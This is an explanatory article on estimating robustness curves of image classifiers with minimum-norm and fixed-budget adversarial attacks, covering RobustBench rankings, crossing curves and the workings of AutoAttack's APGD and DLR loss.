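# Minimum-norm and fixed-budget adversarial attacks for computing robustness curves of image classifiers

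## What a robustness curve is and how the two kinds of attack estimate it

A robustness curve is a graph of how an image classifier's accuracy falls as an attacker alters the images more. The horizontal axis gives the perturbation budget ε, the largest alteration allowed. The vertical axis gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every alteration within the budget. Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers estimate the curve with search algorithms called attacks. A fixed-budget attack takes one value of ε and looks for any alteration within it that produces a wrong label. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest alteration of each image that produces a wrong label.

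An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. For CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on), it returns ten logits. The classifier labels the image with the class that has the largest logit. Rescaling the logits into probabilities doesn't change the label, because it keeps their order. We write f_c(x) for the logit of class c on image x. The classifier is right when the true class, y, has the largest logit. The decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the largest logit.

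An adversarial example is an image x + δ, where x is an ordinary image and δ is a small change chosen so that the classifier gives a wrong label. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes how Szegedy and co-workers came across such images for deep networks around 2014. To understand what the networks had learned, they looked for the smallest change that would flip an image's label. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

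### Measuring the size of a change

The size of a change δ to an image is usually measured with one of four ℓp norms. In a toy image of four values, δ might have the entries 3, 0, −4 and 0. The ℓ0 norm counts the nonzero entries, which gives 2. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 4. A limit on ℓ0 lets an attacker change a few values completely, while a limit on ℓ∞ lets them change every value slightly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as going from sparse to increasingly dense between ℓ0 and ℓ∞.

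The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files commonly store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. The budget therefore lets an attack raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the original scale. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because it cannot go below zero. The attack can change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

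A budget means little unless its norm is stated. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists reference budgets for CIFAR-10 of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, they are 40, 3.0 and 4/255. These budgets do not allow equal amounts of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 reference budget.

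The approach also assumes that a change with a small norm does not alter the picture's true content, but norms are only a crude measure of this. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real-world threats poorly. They defend their use because the limits are precise enough to test against, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic attacks.

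### Two optimisation problems

These are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker has the complete model, including its trained parameters. They are a more demanding test than attacks with less access because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a model that withstands them also withstands attackers with less access, while the reverse does not hold. An attacker with the complete model can compute gradients. Training a network involves computing how its error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the same computation applied to the image shows how the error would change if each colour value moved slightly. One forward pass through the network produces the logits, and one backward pass produces this gradient, which gives a useful direction for changing thousands of colour values at once.

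*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an early attack of this type. The attack takes a small step along the gradient and, if the image is now too far from the original, moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats this until the score stops improving. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, the attack made a simple classifier classify a 3 as a 7. Each step changed the total grey level of the image by 10, and the budget capped the total change at 5,000.

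Modern attacks of both families still use gradient steps, but they solve different problems:

| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ | minimise ‖δ‖p over δ |
| Condition | ‖δ‖p ≤ ε | the largest logit of x + δ belongs to a class other than y |
| Pixel range | every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1 | every value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1 |
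| Result for one image | success or failure at ε | a distance |

Here ‖δ‖p is the size of the change in the chosen norm, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Biggio and Roli use the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, which is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Some papers flip the sign of the loss and minimise it. The pixel-range condition rules out changes that give pixels brightness values an image file can't hold.

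Cinà and colleagues treat fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways to handle the trade-off between causing a confident mistake and keeping the change to the image small. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change and looks for the most confident mistake within that limit, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes any mistake, even a marginal one.

### From distances to a curve

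The minimal distance of an image, d\*(x), is the size of the smallest change that solves the minimum-norm problem. If the classifier already mislabels the original image, the answer is δ = 0 and the distance is 0, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, note. The robustness curve is then

ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d\*(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images).

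The robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose minimal distance exceeds ε, because these images keep their correct label under every change of size ε or less. At ε = 0, this share consists of the images the classifier gets right without an attack, so the curve starts at clean accuracy. The curve never rises as ε grows, because any change that fools the classifier at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. Carlini and colleagues observe that under ℓ∞, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same solid grey, at which point no classifier can do better than guessing.

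Suppose a test set has ten images whose minimal ℓ∞ distances, in units of 1/255, are 0, 1.2, 2.5, 3.9, 5.1, 6.4, 8.3, 9.7, 12.0 and 15.5. The distances can be fractional because attacks usually treat colour values as continuous. The classifier mislabels the image at distance 0 without any attack, so clean accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 4, six images have larger distances, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 8, four images remain and robust accuracy is 40%. At 12, it is 10%, because the image at exactly 12.0 is within reach and only the last one remains. The full curve is a step function that drops by 10 percentage points at each listed distance and reaches zero at 15.5.

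A minimum-norm attack that found all ten distances would give this whole staircase. Carlini and colleagues describe sorting the adversarial examples by distance and then sweeping a threshold along them. No further attack is needed for any budget.

A perfect fixed-budget attack at 8 would succeed on the five images with distances from 1.2 to 6.4. With the image that was already misclassified, that gives a robust accuracy of 40%. The sizes of the changes it returns are poor substitutes for the distances, because maximising a loss favours using the whole budget, and the attack may well return a change of size 8 for the image at 1.2. The result therefore shows only that the curve is no higher than 40% beyond 8 and somewhere between 40% and 90% below 8. A second classifier with one distance of 0, five of 7.9 and four of 8.1 would also score 40% at 8, but its robust accuracy would be 90% at 4 and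 zero at 12, so its curve would cross the first one. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks for testing at a fixed budget, also returns one robust accuracy per run, so finding more points of the curve requires running it again at other budgets.

Each norm has its own curve, and in general the curve for one norm does not determine the curve for another. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, show that for a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves differ only in horizontal scale. A curved boundary can break this relationship. In their example, all the points lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 curve has a single jump. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves change in several steps because the same points lie at various distances in those norms. For any classifier, a change to an input is never larger in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2,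 or larger in ℓ2 than in ℓ1, so at the same numerical ε the ℓ∞ budget admits the most changes and robust accuracy is lowest there.

### Why an attack can only overestimate robustness

This assumes that the minimal distances are known, but for networks of realistic size they are not. A minimum-norm attack returns an adversarial example that the classifier verifiably mislabels, so the size of its perturbation, d(x), is at least the minimal distance d\*(x). It may be larger, because the search follows gradients over an irregular surface and can settle in a local minimum. The estimate therefore counts every image that truly survives at ε, and possibly some that do not, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one at every budget.

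Fixed-budget attacks have the same bias. A success at ε proves that the image is not robust at that budget. A failure may mean that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the attack missed one, and the score counts both cases as robust. So wherever the curves from two attacks on the same model and images differ, the lower one is the better estimate.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from sums, multiplications by constants and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is a reason not to expect a quick exact method. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so finding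 an input that changes the network's answer can be as hard as finding values that make the formula true.

That result is about the worst case, and networks trained on photographs might be easier. Marro and Lombardi also compared attacks with exact distances, on networks small enough to compute them. The distances from seven attacks taken together were on average between 2.04% and 4.65% longer than the exact ones. This is encouraging, but it comes from small models for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about large networks trained to resist attack.

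A small error in the distances can change the estimated robust accuracy at some budgets. Suppose an attack on the ten images returns every distance 5% too long. At a budget of 8 the estimate stays the same, because the image at 6.4 moves only to 6.7. At a budget of 4 it rises from 60% to 70%, because the image at 3.9 moves to about 4.1. At a budget of 12 it rises from 10% to 20%, because the image at 12.0 moves to 12.6. With thousands of images the steps are much finer, but the error at any budget still depends on how many images lie at or just below it.

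### Where the idea came from

Robustness curves began in computer security. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) proposed testing classifiers against attacks of growing strength. They plotted the performance of eight spam filters against the number of words a spammer could add or disguise in each email, where zero words gives the ordinary test result. The filters performed almost equally well without an attack, and each became useless at between 30 and 50 changed words. *Wild Patterns* calls such a plot a security evaluation curve. The name "robustness curve" comes from Göpfert and colleagues, who plot the share of errors, so their curve rises and equals 1 − ρ(ε). They left estimating such curves for deep networks to future work. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plotted accuracy against budget for eight CIFAR-10 models by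 running attacks at different budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) used attacks to approximate the minimal distances.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli argue against using minimum-norm attacks to evaluate robustness, calling it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that a real attacker would aim for a confident mistake within whatever limit applies, and that minimal perturbations support guarantees only about an average level of change, not about the worst case. The objection about averages is fair against a paper that reports only a mean distance, but it doesn't apply to a robustness curve, because the complete list of distances gives the share of images the attack can get misclassified at every budget. The objection about confidence is stronger, because an example that barely crosses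 the decision boundary may stop working after a slight adjustment to the model. That matters for studying how attacks transfer to other models, but a robustness curve describes one fixed model and counts marginal and confident mistakes equally. Biggio and Roli later co-authored the 2021 paper by Pintor and colleagues, which prefers minimum-norm attacks for evaluating robustness because they give the accuracy at any budget without a second run.

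## When one perturbation budget is enough and when it misleads

Before choosing an attack, an evaluator must decide whether the question requires the whole robustness curve or only one point on it. Most published results give one point. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert reviewed 22 adversarial robustness papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range. Habit probably explains some of this, but a single budget also has advantages.

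### The case for one budget

Stating a budget lets other people check the claim that a model is robust. The budget is part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do and know, such as "any change of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞, with full access to the model". Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around such threat models, because the field had produced more than 3,000 papers and it was still unclear which defences worked. They use the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves, under the threat model it was trained for.

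Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, reasoning that changes this small should not alter an image's true label. Measurements by Risse and colleagues allow a rough check. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two from different classes are 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. No classifier can be robust on both images once the budget reaches half that distance, about 34/255, because the image midway between them is then within the budget of both and can have only one label. The conventional budget of 8/255 is well below this limit. Among 10,000 images of German traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, which lowers the limit to about 9/255, so the budget conventional for CIFAR-10 may be nearly impossible to satisfy on this data set.

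Results can also be compared across years when every paper uses the same fixed budget. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an influential network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, the best entry from 2021 has 66.56%, and the leader, from 2024, has 73.71%.

A single budget also gives critics a definite target. They can refute a claimed robust accuracy at 8/255 by finding adversarial examples within 8/255 for enough of the images. RobustBench lists each model's AutoAttack result beside the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has established, including by adaptive attacks, which are tailored to one defence. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but an attack that replaced its unhelpful gradients with approximate ones brought it down to 73.10% and second place. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial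 examples made for a different network. Readers still have to check which column a figure comes from. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model and gives its robust accuracy as 75.28%, the AutoAttack figure, rather than 73.10%.

### RobustBench in 2026

In July 2026, Bunzel counted 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards: 98 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 38 for CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞, and 30 for ImageNet under ℓ∞. None of the four covers ℓ0 or ℓ1. The CIFAR-10 entries stop in 2024, so they don't include the newest defences.

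Researchers still use RobustBench's perturbation budgets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests at 8/255 by default, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) identifies the models it compares by their RobustBench rank.

Using the same ε does not guarantee comparable numbers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* evaluates on a quarter of the test images and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, almost three points above the leaderboard's top entry. But their model starts from a random internal state on each run, and RobustBench does not admit randomised models. They also tested it with a different version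 of AutoAttack, and they treat the leaderboard's figures only as context.

### How two curves can change places

One model can be more robust than another at one perturbation budget and less robust at a different one, so the choice of budget can favor either model. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with a toy data set and two classifiers that both label every point correctly. The first has a smooth decision boundary, with half of the points within ε of it and the other half more than 2ε away. The second has a wavy boundary, and every point lies between ε and 2ε from it. At a budget of ε, the smooth classifier has a robust accuracy of 50% and the wavy one 100%. At 2ε, the smooth classifier still has 50%, but the wavy one has 0%.

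Testing at several budgets can still mislead. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a data set with two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second.

The proof uses single numbers as inputs, and a small example shows how it works. Let the lists be {2, 6} and {4, 8}. Classifier A assigns class 1 to every number at or above −8, and classifier B to every number at or above 8. The data set has four inputs of class 0, two at −11 and two at −15, and three inputs of class 1, one at 9 and two at 13. Both classifiers label all seven correctly. The class 0 inputs lie 3 or 7 away from A's boundary but at least 19 away from B's. The class 1 inputs lie 1 or 5 away from B's boundary but at least 17 away from A's. At budgets up to 8, an attacker can therefore fool A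 only on class 0 and B only on class 1.

| Budget | Inputs A still gets right | Inputs B still gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 |

The more robust classifier changes from each budget to the next. Because each classifier is vulnerable on different inputs, whoever designs the data set can shape the two robustness curves independently, and a longer list of budgets only requires more inputs. The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, but it gives no reason to think they are common among networks trained on photographs.

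### Crossings between trained networks

The RobustBench leaderboard gives evidence that robustness curves cross. It lists clean accuracy, where each curve starts, and robust accuracy at 8/255. The leader has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, while a model called MixedNUTS has 95.19% and 69.71%. The MixedNUTS curve starts higher but is lower at 8/255, so the two curves must cross in between, provided the attacks have not badly overestimated either model's robust accuracy. The same holds for any two models whose order differs between the two measures. The leaderboard does not show where the curves cross, so someone who expects an attacker to stay within, say, 2/255 cannot tell from it which model would be more accurate.

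Risse and colleagues measured crossings directly on small CIFAR-10 networks. They compared four training methods designed to make a network robust. The first is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. The second minimises a loss designed for robustness. The third combines adversarial training with a term that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, and the fourth pushes them away in several norms at once. Their results, converted here from errors to robust accuracies, were:

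| ℓ∞ budget | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Boundary term with adversarial training | Boundary term for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 normally use.

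These networks have only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, far fewer than the models at the top of RobustBench. The ℓ∞ attack was a standard gradient attack with default settings, and a stronger attack might well reverse the one-point gap at 8/255 between adversarial training and the method for several norms. The other change is harder to dismiss, because adversarial training goes from five points ahead of the robust loss at 1/255 to eleven points behind it at 4/255.

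In the same experiments, the curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, change slope at about 0.1, the budget used to train the networks. Risse and colleagues read this as a possible sign of overfitting to the budget. If training pushes decision boundaries only just past the tested budget, the score at that budget improves, but the model gains very little against a slightly stronger attacker. A robustness curve shows the resulting drop in robustness beyond the tested budget.

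Other crossings lie at budgets that few evaluators would care about. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES, on CIFAR-10. Under an iterative gradient attack, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% at 8/255 and was still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255), but it had fallen behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). Dong and colleagues conclude from such reversals that curves should be the main way to report robustness. This reversal, however, is a weak argument against testing at 8/255, because the order there still holds at 13/255, and by 38/255 the allowed perturbations of the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes already overlap.

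The choice of norm can also change how models rank, and Göpfert and colleagues call the choices of norm and budget "somewhat arbitrary". Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to test several models, including one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations and one trained against ℓ1 perturbations. The ℓ∞-trained model has the higher robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget (66.5% versus 35.5%) but the lower at an ℓ1 budget of 12 (9.1% versus 52.0%). An evaluator would see this reversal only by testing under both norms, so a full ℓ∞ curve would not be enough.

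### How unstable are the rankings?

Scionis and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on rankings. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, and ranked the models at each budget. Over the range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

A change of rank may reflect a very small change in accuracy. The ten budgets are the usual reference budget and nine others that the researchers set at percentiles of the distances their attacks had found. They therefore range from budgets at which the models still classify most images correctly under attack to budgets at which they classify few correctly. The models' accuracies cluster near their clean values at the low end and near zero at the high end, so at either end a difference of a percentage point or two can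 move a model several ranks.

Models also tend to have similar robust accuracies at the reference budget. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the models ranked ninth to thirteenth range from 65.8% to 64.2%. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the top three have 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. Each test used 1,000 images, so first and third place differ by only nine images. If two models get different results on 100 of 1,000 images, the standard error of the gap between them is about one percentage point (√100 ÷ 1,000). A new sample of images could easily change the order of those three ImageNet models, even at the same budget.

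The CIFAR-10 result is also weaker because its ℓ2 ranking covers 20 models, of which only four were trained specifically for ℓ2. Twelve were trained for ℓ∞, two for ℓ0, one for ℓ1, and one for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together. As expected, models trained for different kinds of perturbation lose accuracy at different rates under ℓ2. RobustBench tries to avoid such mixtures by matching the test to the training, so the figure of 17 out of 20 is little evidence of how stable its ℓ2 leaderboard is. The ImageNet result does not have this problem, because all ten models were trained for ℓ∞.

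Scionis and colleagues plot two pairs of models that change order only beyond the reference budget, one under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet, which they describe as the only ℓ∞ case they observed. At 4/255, one ImageNet model leads the other by 53.9% to 45.2%, but it falls behind at some larger budget. That lead is well outside sampling error, so an evaluator who saw only the result at 4/255 would not expect the reversal.

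At 4/255, four other models score between the two in this ℓ∞ crossing. When the top and bottom models of such a group change places, every model in the middle must change places with at least one of them. At least four more pairs must therefore cross beyond 4/255, although perhaps by margins too small to count as clear cases. In the CIFAR-10 example, eleven models score between the two that swap. Crossings are thus more common than the two plotted pairs suggest, but one model with an unusually steep or flat curve can cause a dozen of them. A better test would include only models trained for the norm in question and count only reversals larger than the sampling error.

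Some of the researchers who argue for curves also develop the attacks that produce them. Scionis and colleagues introduce a minimum-norm attack and propose their attack ensembles as a replacement for fixed-budget leaderboards. Several of them also worked on the minimum-norm attack that Pintor and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers who support fixed-budget leaderboards have a similar interest, since two of those behind RobustBench, Croce and Hein, also created AutoAttack. The rank study, however, used AutoAttack for its rankings, so its result does not depend on the strength of its authors' own attacks.

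### Matching the test to the question

One budget is enough for a regression test, in which a team has retrained or compressed a model and wants to know whether its robustness has dropped. The team runs the same attack at the same budget on the same images against both the old and new versions. The old model should classify a moderate share of the images correctly at that budget, because a model with a robust accuracy of 2% has almost no room to get worse. The test can miss a loss at other budgets, so a team that also cares about very small perturbations should add a second, lower budget.

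One budget is also enough when the question already specifies it. If a buyer requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% at 4/255, the rest of the curve doesn't affect whether the model passes. To check a published figure or claim a place on a leaderboard, an evaluator has to use the same budget, attack, and rules about which images and models count.

An evaluator who must choose between two defences without knowing the attacker's perturbation budget needs both robustness curves, up to the largest budget at which the images keep their true labels. If one curve is higher throughout, that defence is the better choice whatever the attacker's budget. If the curves cross at, say, 6/255, the choice depends on whether the attacker's budget is likely to be above or below 6/255, which further testing cannot determine. If the type of perturbation is also unknown, the evaluator needs curves in more than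 one norm.

Rejecting a clearly worse defence doesn't require a full-strength attack. Scionis and colleagues describe a team that already has a thorough robustness curve for its current defence and tests a new candidate with an attack that takes little compute. More attack effort can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the current defence's curve everywhere, the team can reject the candidate. Strictly, both curves are estimates, and a new attack might lower the current defence's curve too. This is unlikely to matter in their example, where the current defence has a robust accuracy of 66.5% at 8/255 under AutoAttack and the candidate has 35.5%, but it would be a serious concern if the gap were only two points.

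If the evaluator knows the attacker's strength roughly, for example that it lies between 4/255 and 8/255, two fixed-budget runs may be enough, because robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows. If model A has a higher robust accuracy at 8/255 than model B has at 4/255, then A is ahead at every budget in between. Among the small CIFAR-10 networks above, the one trained with the robust loss has 27% at 8/255 and the one trained with the method for several norms has 26% at 4/255, so the first is ahead throughout the range if the estimates are accurate. Adversarial training is behind the robust loss at both budgets, but its 32% at 4/255 is above 27%, so it could still be ahead somewhere between them.

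## How a fixed-budget ensemble produces one robust accuracy

AutoAttack takes a classifier, a set of labelled images, a norm and one perturbation budget, and returns the share of images on which all four of its attacks fail. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a test that needs no tuning, so that the result would not depend on the user's skill. Two of the four attacks are refinements of projected gradient descent (PGD), then the most popular way to test robustness.

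### Projected gradient descent

PGD searches the ε-ball, meaning all images within distance ε of the original, for the one with the highest loss. (The word "descent" comes from problems where the goal is a low value; here the method climbs.) It starts from the original image or from a random point in the ball and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the image after k updates, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Under ℓ∞ the update uses only the signs of the gradient, so every colour value moves up or down by the same step size η. P combines projection, which pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from its original, with clipping, which pulls back any value below 0 or above 1.

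Suppose the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 100 might start at 103. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and 109, which projection reduces to 108, and it stays there until the gradient changes sign. A red value of 3 whose gradient stays negative stops at 0. Under ℓ2, the step is the gradient scaled to length η, and projection shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same factor. If the perturbation has length 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, each entry shrinks to 62.5% of its size.

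PGD can end at a local maximum of the loss where the classifier still predicts the right label. Evaluators therefore often run it several times from different random starts, and count the image as broken if any run produces a wrong label.

### Why a success is not a distance

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the classifier's probability for the true class. If only two classes are in contention, the label flips when p_y falls below 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. The loss keeps rising as p_y falls, reaching 4.6 at a probability of 0.01, so PGD continues past the decision boundary towards increasingly confident mistakes. A larger change usually permits a higher loss, and the updates push most colour values to the edge of the ball. The objective does not favour smaller perturbations, so a success at 8/255 proves only that the minimal distance is at most 8/255.

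Stopping at the first wrong label does little to reduce a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. A random start shifts each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by an independent amount between −ε and ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest shift, and at least one shift is almost certain to be close to the limit, so the norm is nearly ε before the first update.

### Auto-PGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Croce and Hein also found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, so running PGD for longer may not strengthen the attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), adjusts the step size during the run, so the user sets only the number of iterations.

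The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the ball. Under ℓ∞, a step of that size takes every colour value with a nonzero gradient straight to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started. From the second update on, APGD adds momentum. It computes an ordinary PGD step to a point zₖ₊₁, and then moves to

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

which combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement.

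At certain checkpoints APGD decides whether to halve the step size. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations and the second after another 19%. The intervals go on shrinking by three percentage points each time, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

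- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

At least 17 of the first 22 updates, for example, must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. After each halving, the search restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. It explores the ball with long steps early on, then refines the best point with shorter ones. If the step size is halved at every checkpoint, it is ε/64 for the last few updates.

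Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Three versions used momentum and three did not, and each group covered three step sizes. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest. APGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, against 54.84% for the PGD version that did best most often. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't need a step size tuned for each model.

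The budget ε sets the range of the random start, the projection at every update and the first step size, which determines all later ones. Changing ε therefore changes the whole search path, and a run at 8/255 can't be stopped early to give the result at 4/255. An evaluator could shrink the finished perturbations to 4/255 and test each with one forward pass. Any that still fool the classifier would be valid adversarial examples, but the rest would be weak evidence of robustness at 4/255, because APGD never searched the smaller ball. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack with several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images for each model, and each budget added one point to the curve.

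### Two losses

Maximizing cross-entropy makes the true class less probable, but the predicted label changes only when another class becomes more probable than the true one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two attacks on the same image at 8/255. The first reduced the true class to 30.25%, but it failed because the next most probable class had only 20.24%. The second succeeded because it raised a single wrong class to 57.45%, although it left the true class at 34.74%. The failed attempt had the higher cross-entropy, 1.196 against 1.057. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD failed on 190 images on which an older attack succeeded, and PGD's failed attempts had a higher average loss than the older attack's successes.

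Cross-entropy also depends on the scale of the logits. Write z_c for the logit of class c and p_c for its probability, which is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The gradient of the loss is then

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, with the sum over the wrong classes.

Suppose an image has logits 5, 3 and 1 for three classes, and the first class is the true one. Its probability is about 0.87, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the predicted label of every image unchanged, but it reduces the probability of the second class to about e^(−200), which is too small for the usual single-precision arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero and p_y to one, so every term of the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to step in.

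To avoid this, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) ÷ (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For the logits 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.5. For 500, 300 and 100, it is −200 ÷ 400, also −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by a positive factor doesn't change the loss or its gradient, because the factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. Adding a constant to all the logits has no effect either, because the formula contains only differences between logits.

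The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is right and turns positive once it is wrong. It can keep rising after that. If a wrong class has logit 5, the true class 3 and the remaining class 1, the loss is 0.5. If the true class instead has logit 1 and the remaining class 3, the loss is 1. Maximizing DLR therefore doesn't make an attack stop at the decision boundary, and neither does maximizing cross-entropy.

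A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class, t. The targeted DLR loss puts z_t in place of the largest wrong logit. It also replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. Without this averaging, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal. The loss would then stay at −1, with zero gradient, as long as the ranking didn't change.

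The choice of loss mattered more than the new rule for step sizes. On the same 43 models, APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss. The plain logit difference that Biggio and Roli use came close, at 49.46%, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For models trained under ℓ2, the three losses did about equally well.

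### The four parts of AutoAttack

| Part | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | gradient steps towards any wrong class | one run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD on DLR | gradient steps towards each of 9 wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the nearest point across the boundary with each of 9 wrong classes | 100 iterations per class |
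| Square Attack | random changes, using the class scores but no gradients | one run of 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leave 990 untried on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein chose targeted attacks because they were usually stronger. Outside MNIST, targeted APGD with nine classes gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted APGD with five random restarts on 35 of 36 models, and on one of them it lowered the estimate from 48.41% to 35.93%. They also chose targeted FAB because the untargeted version computes the gradient of every class at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes.

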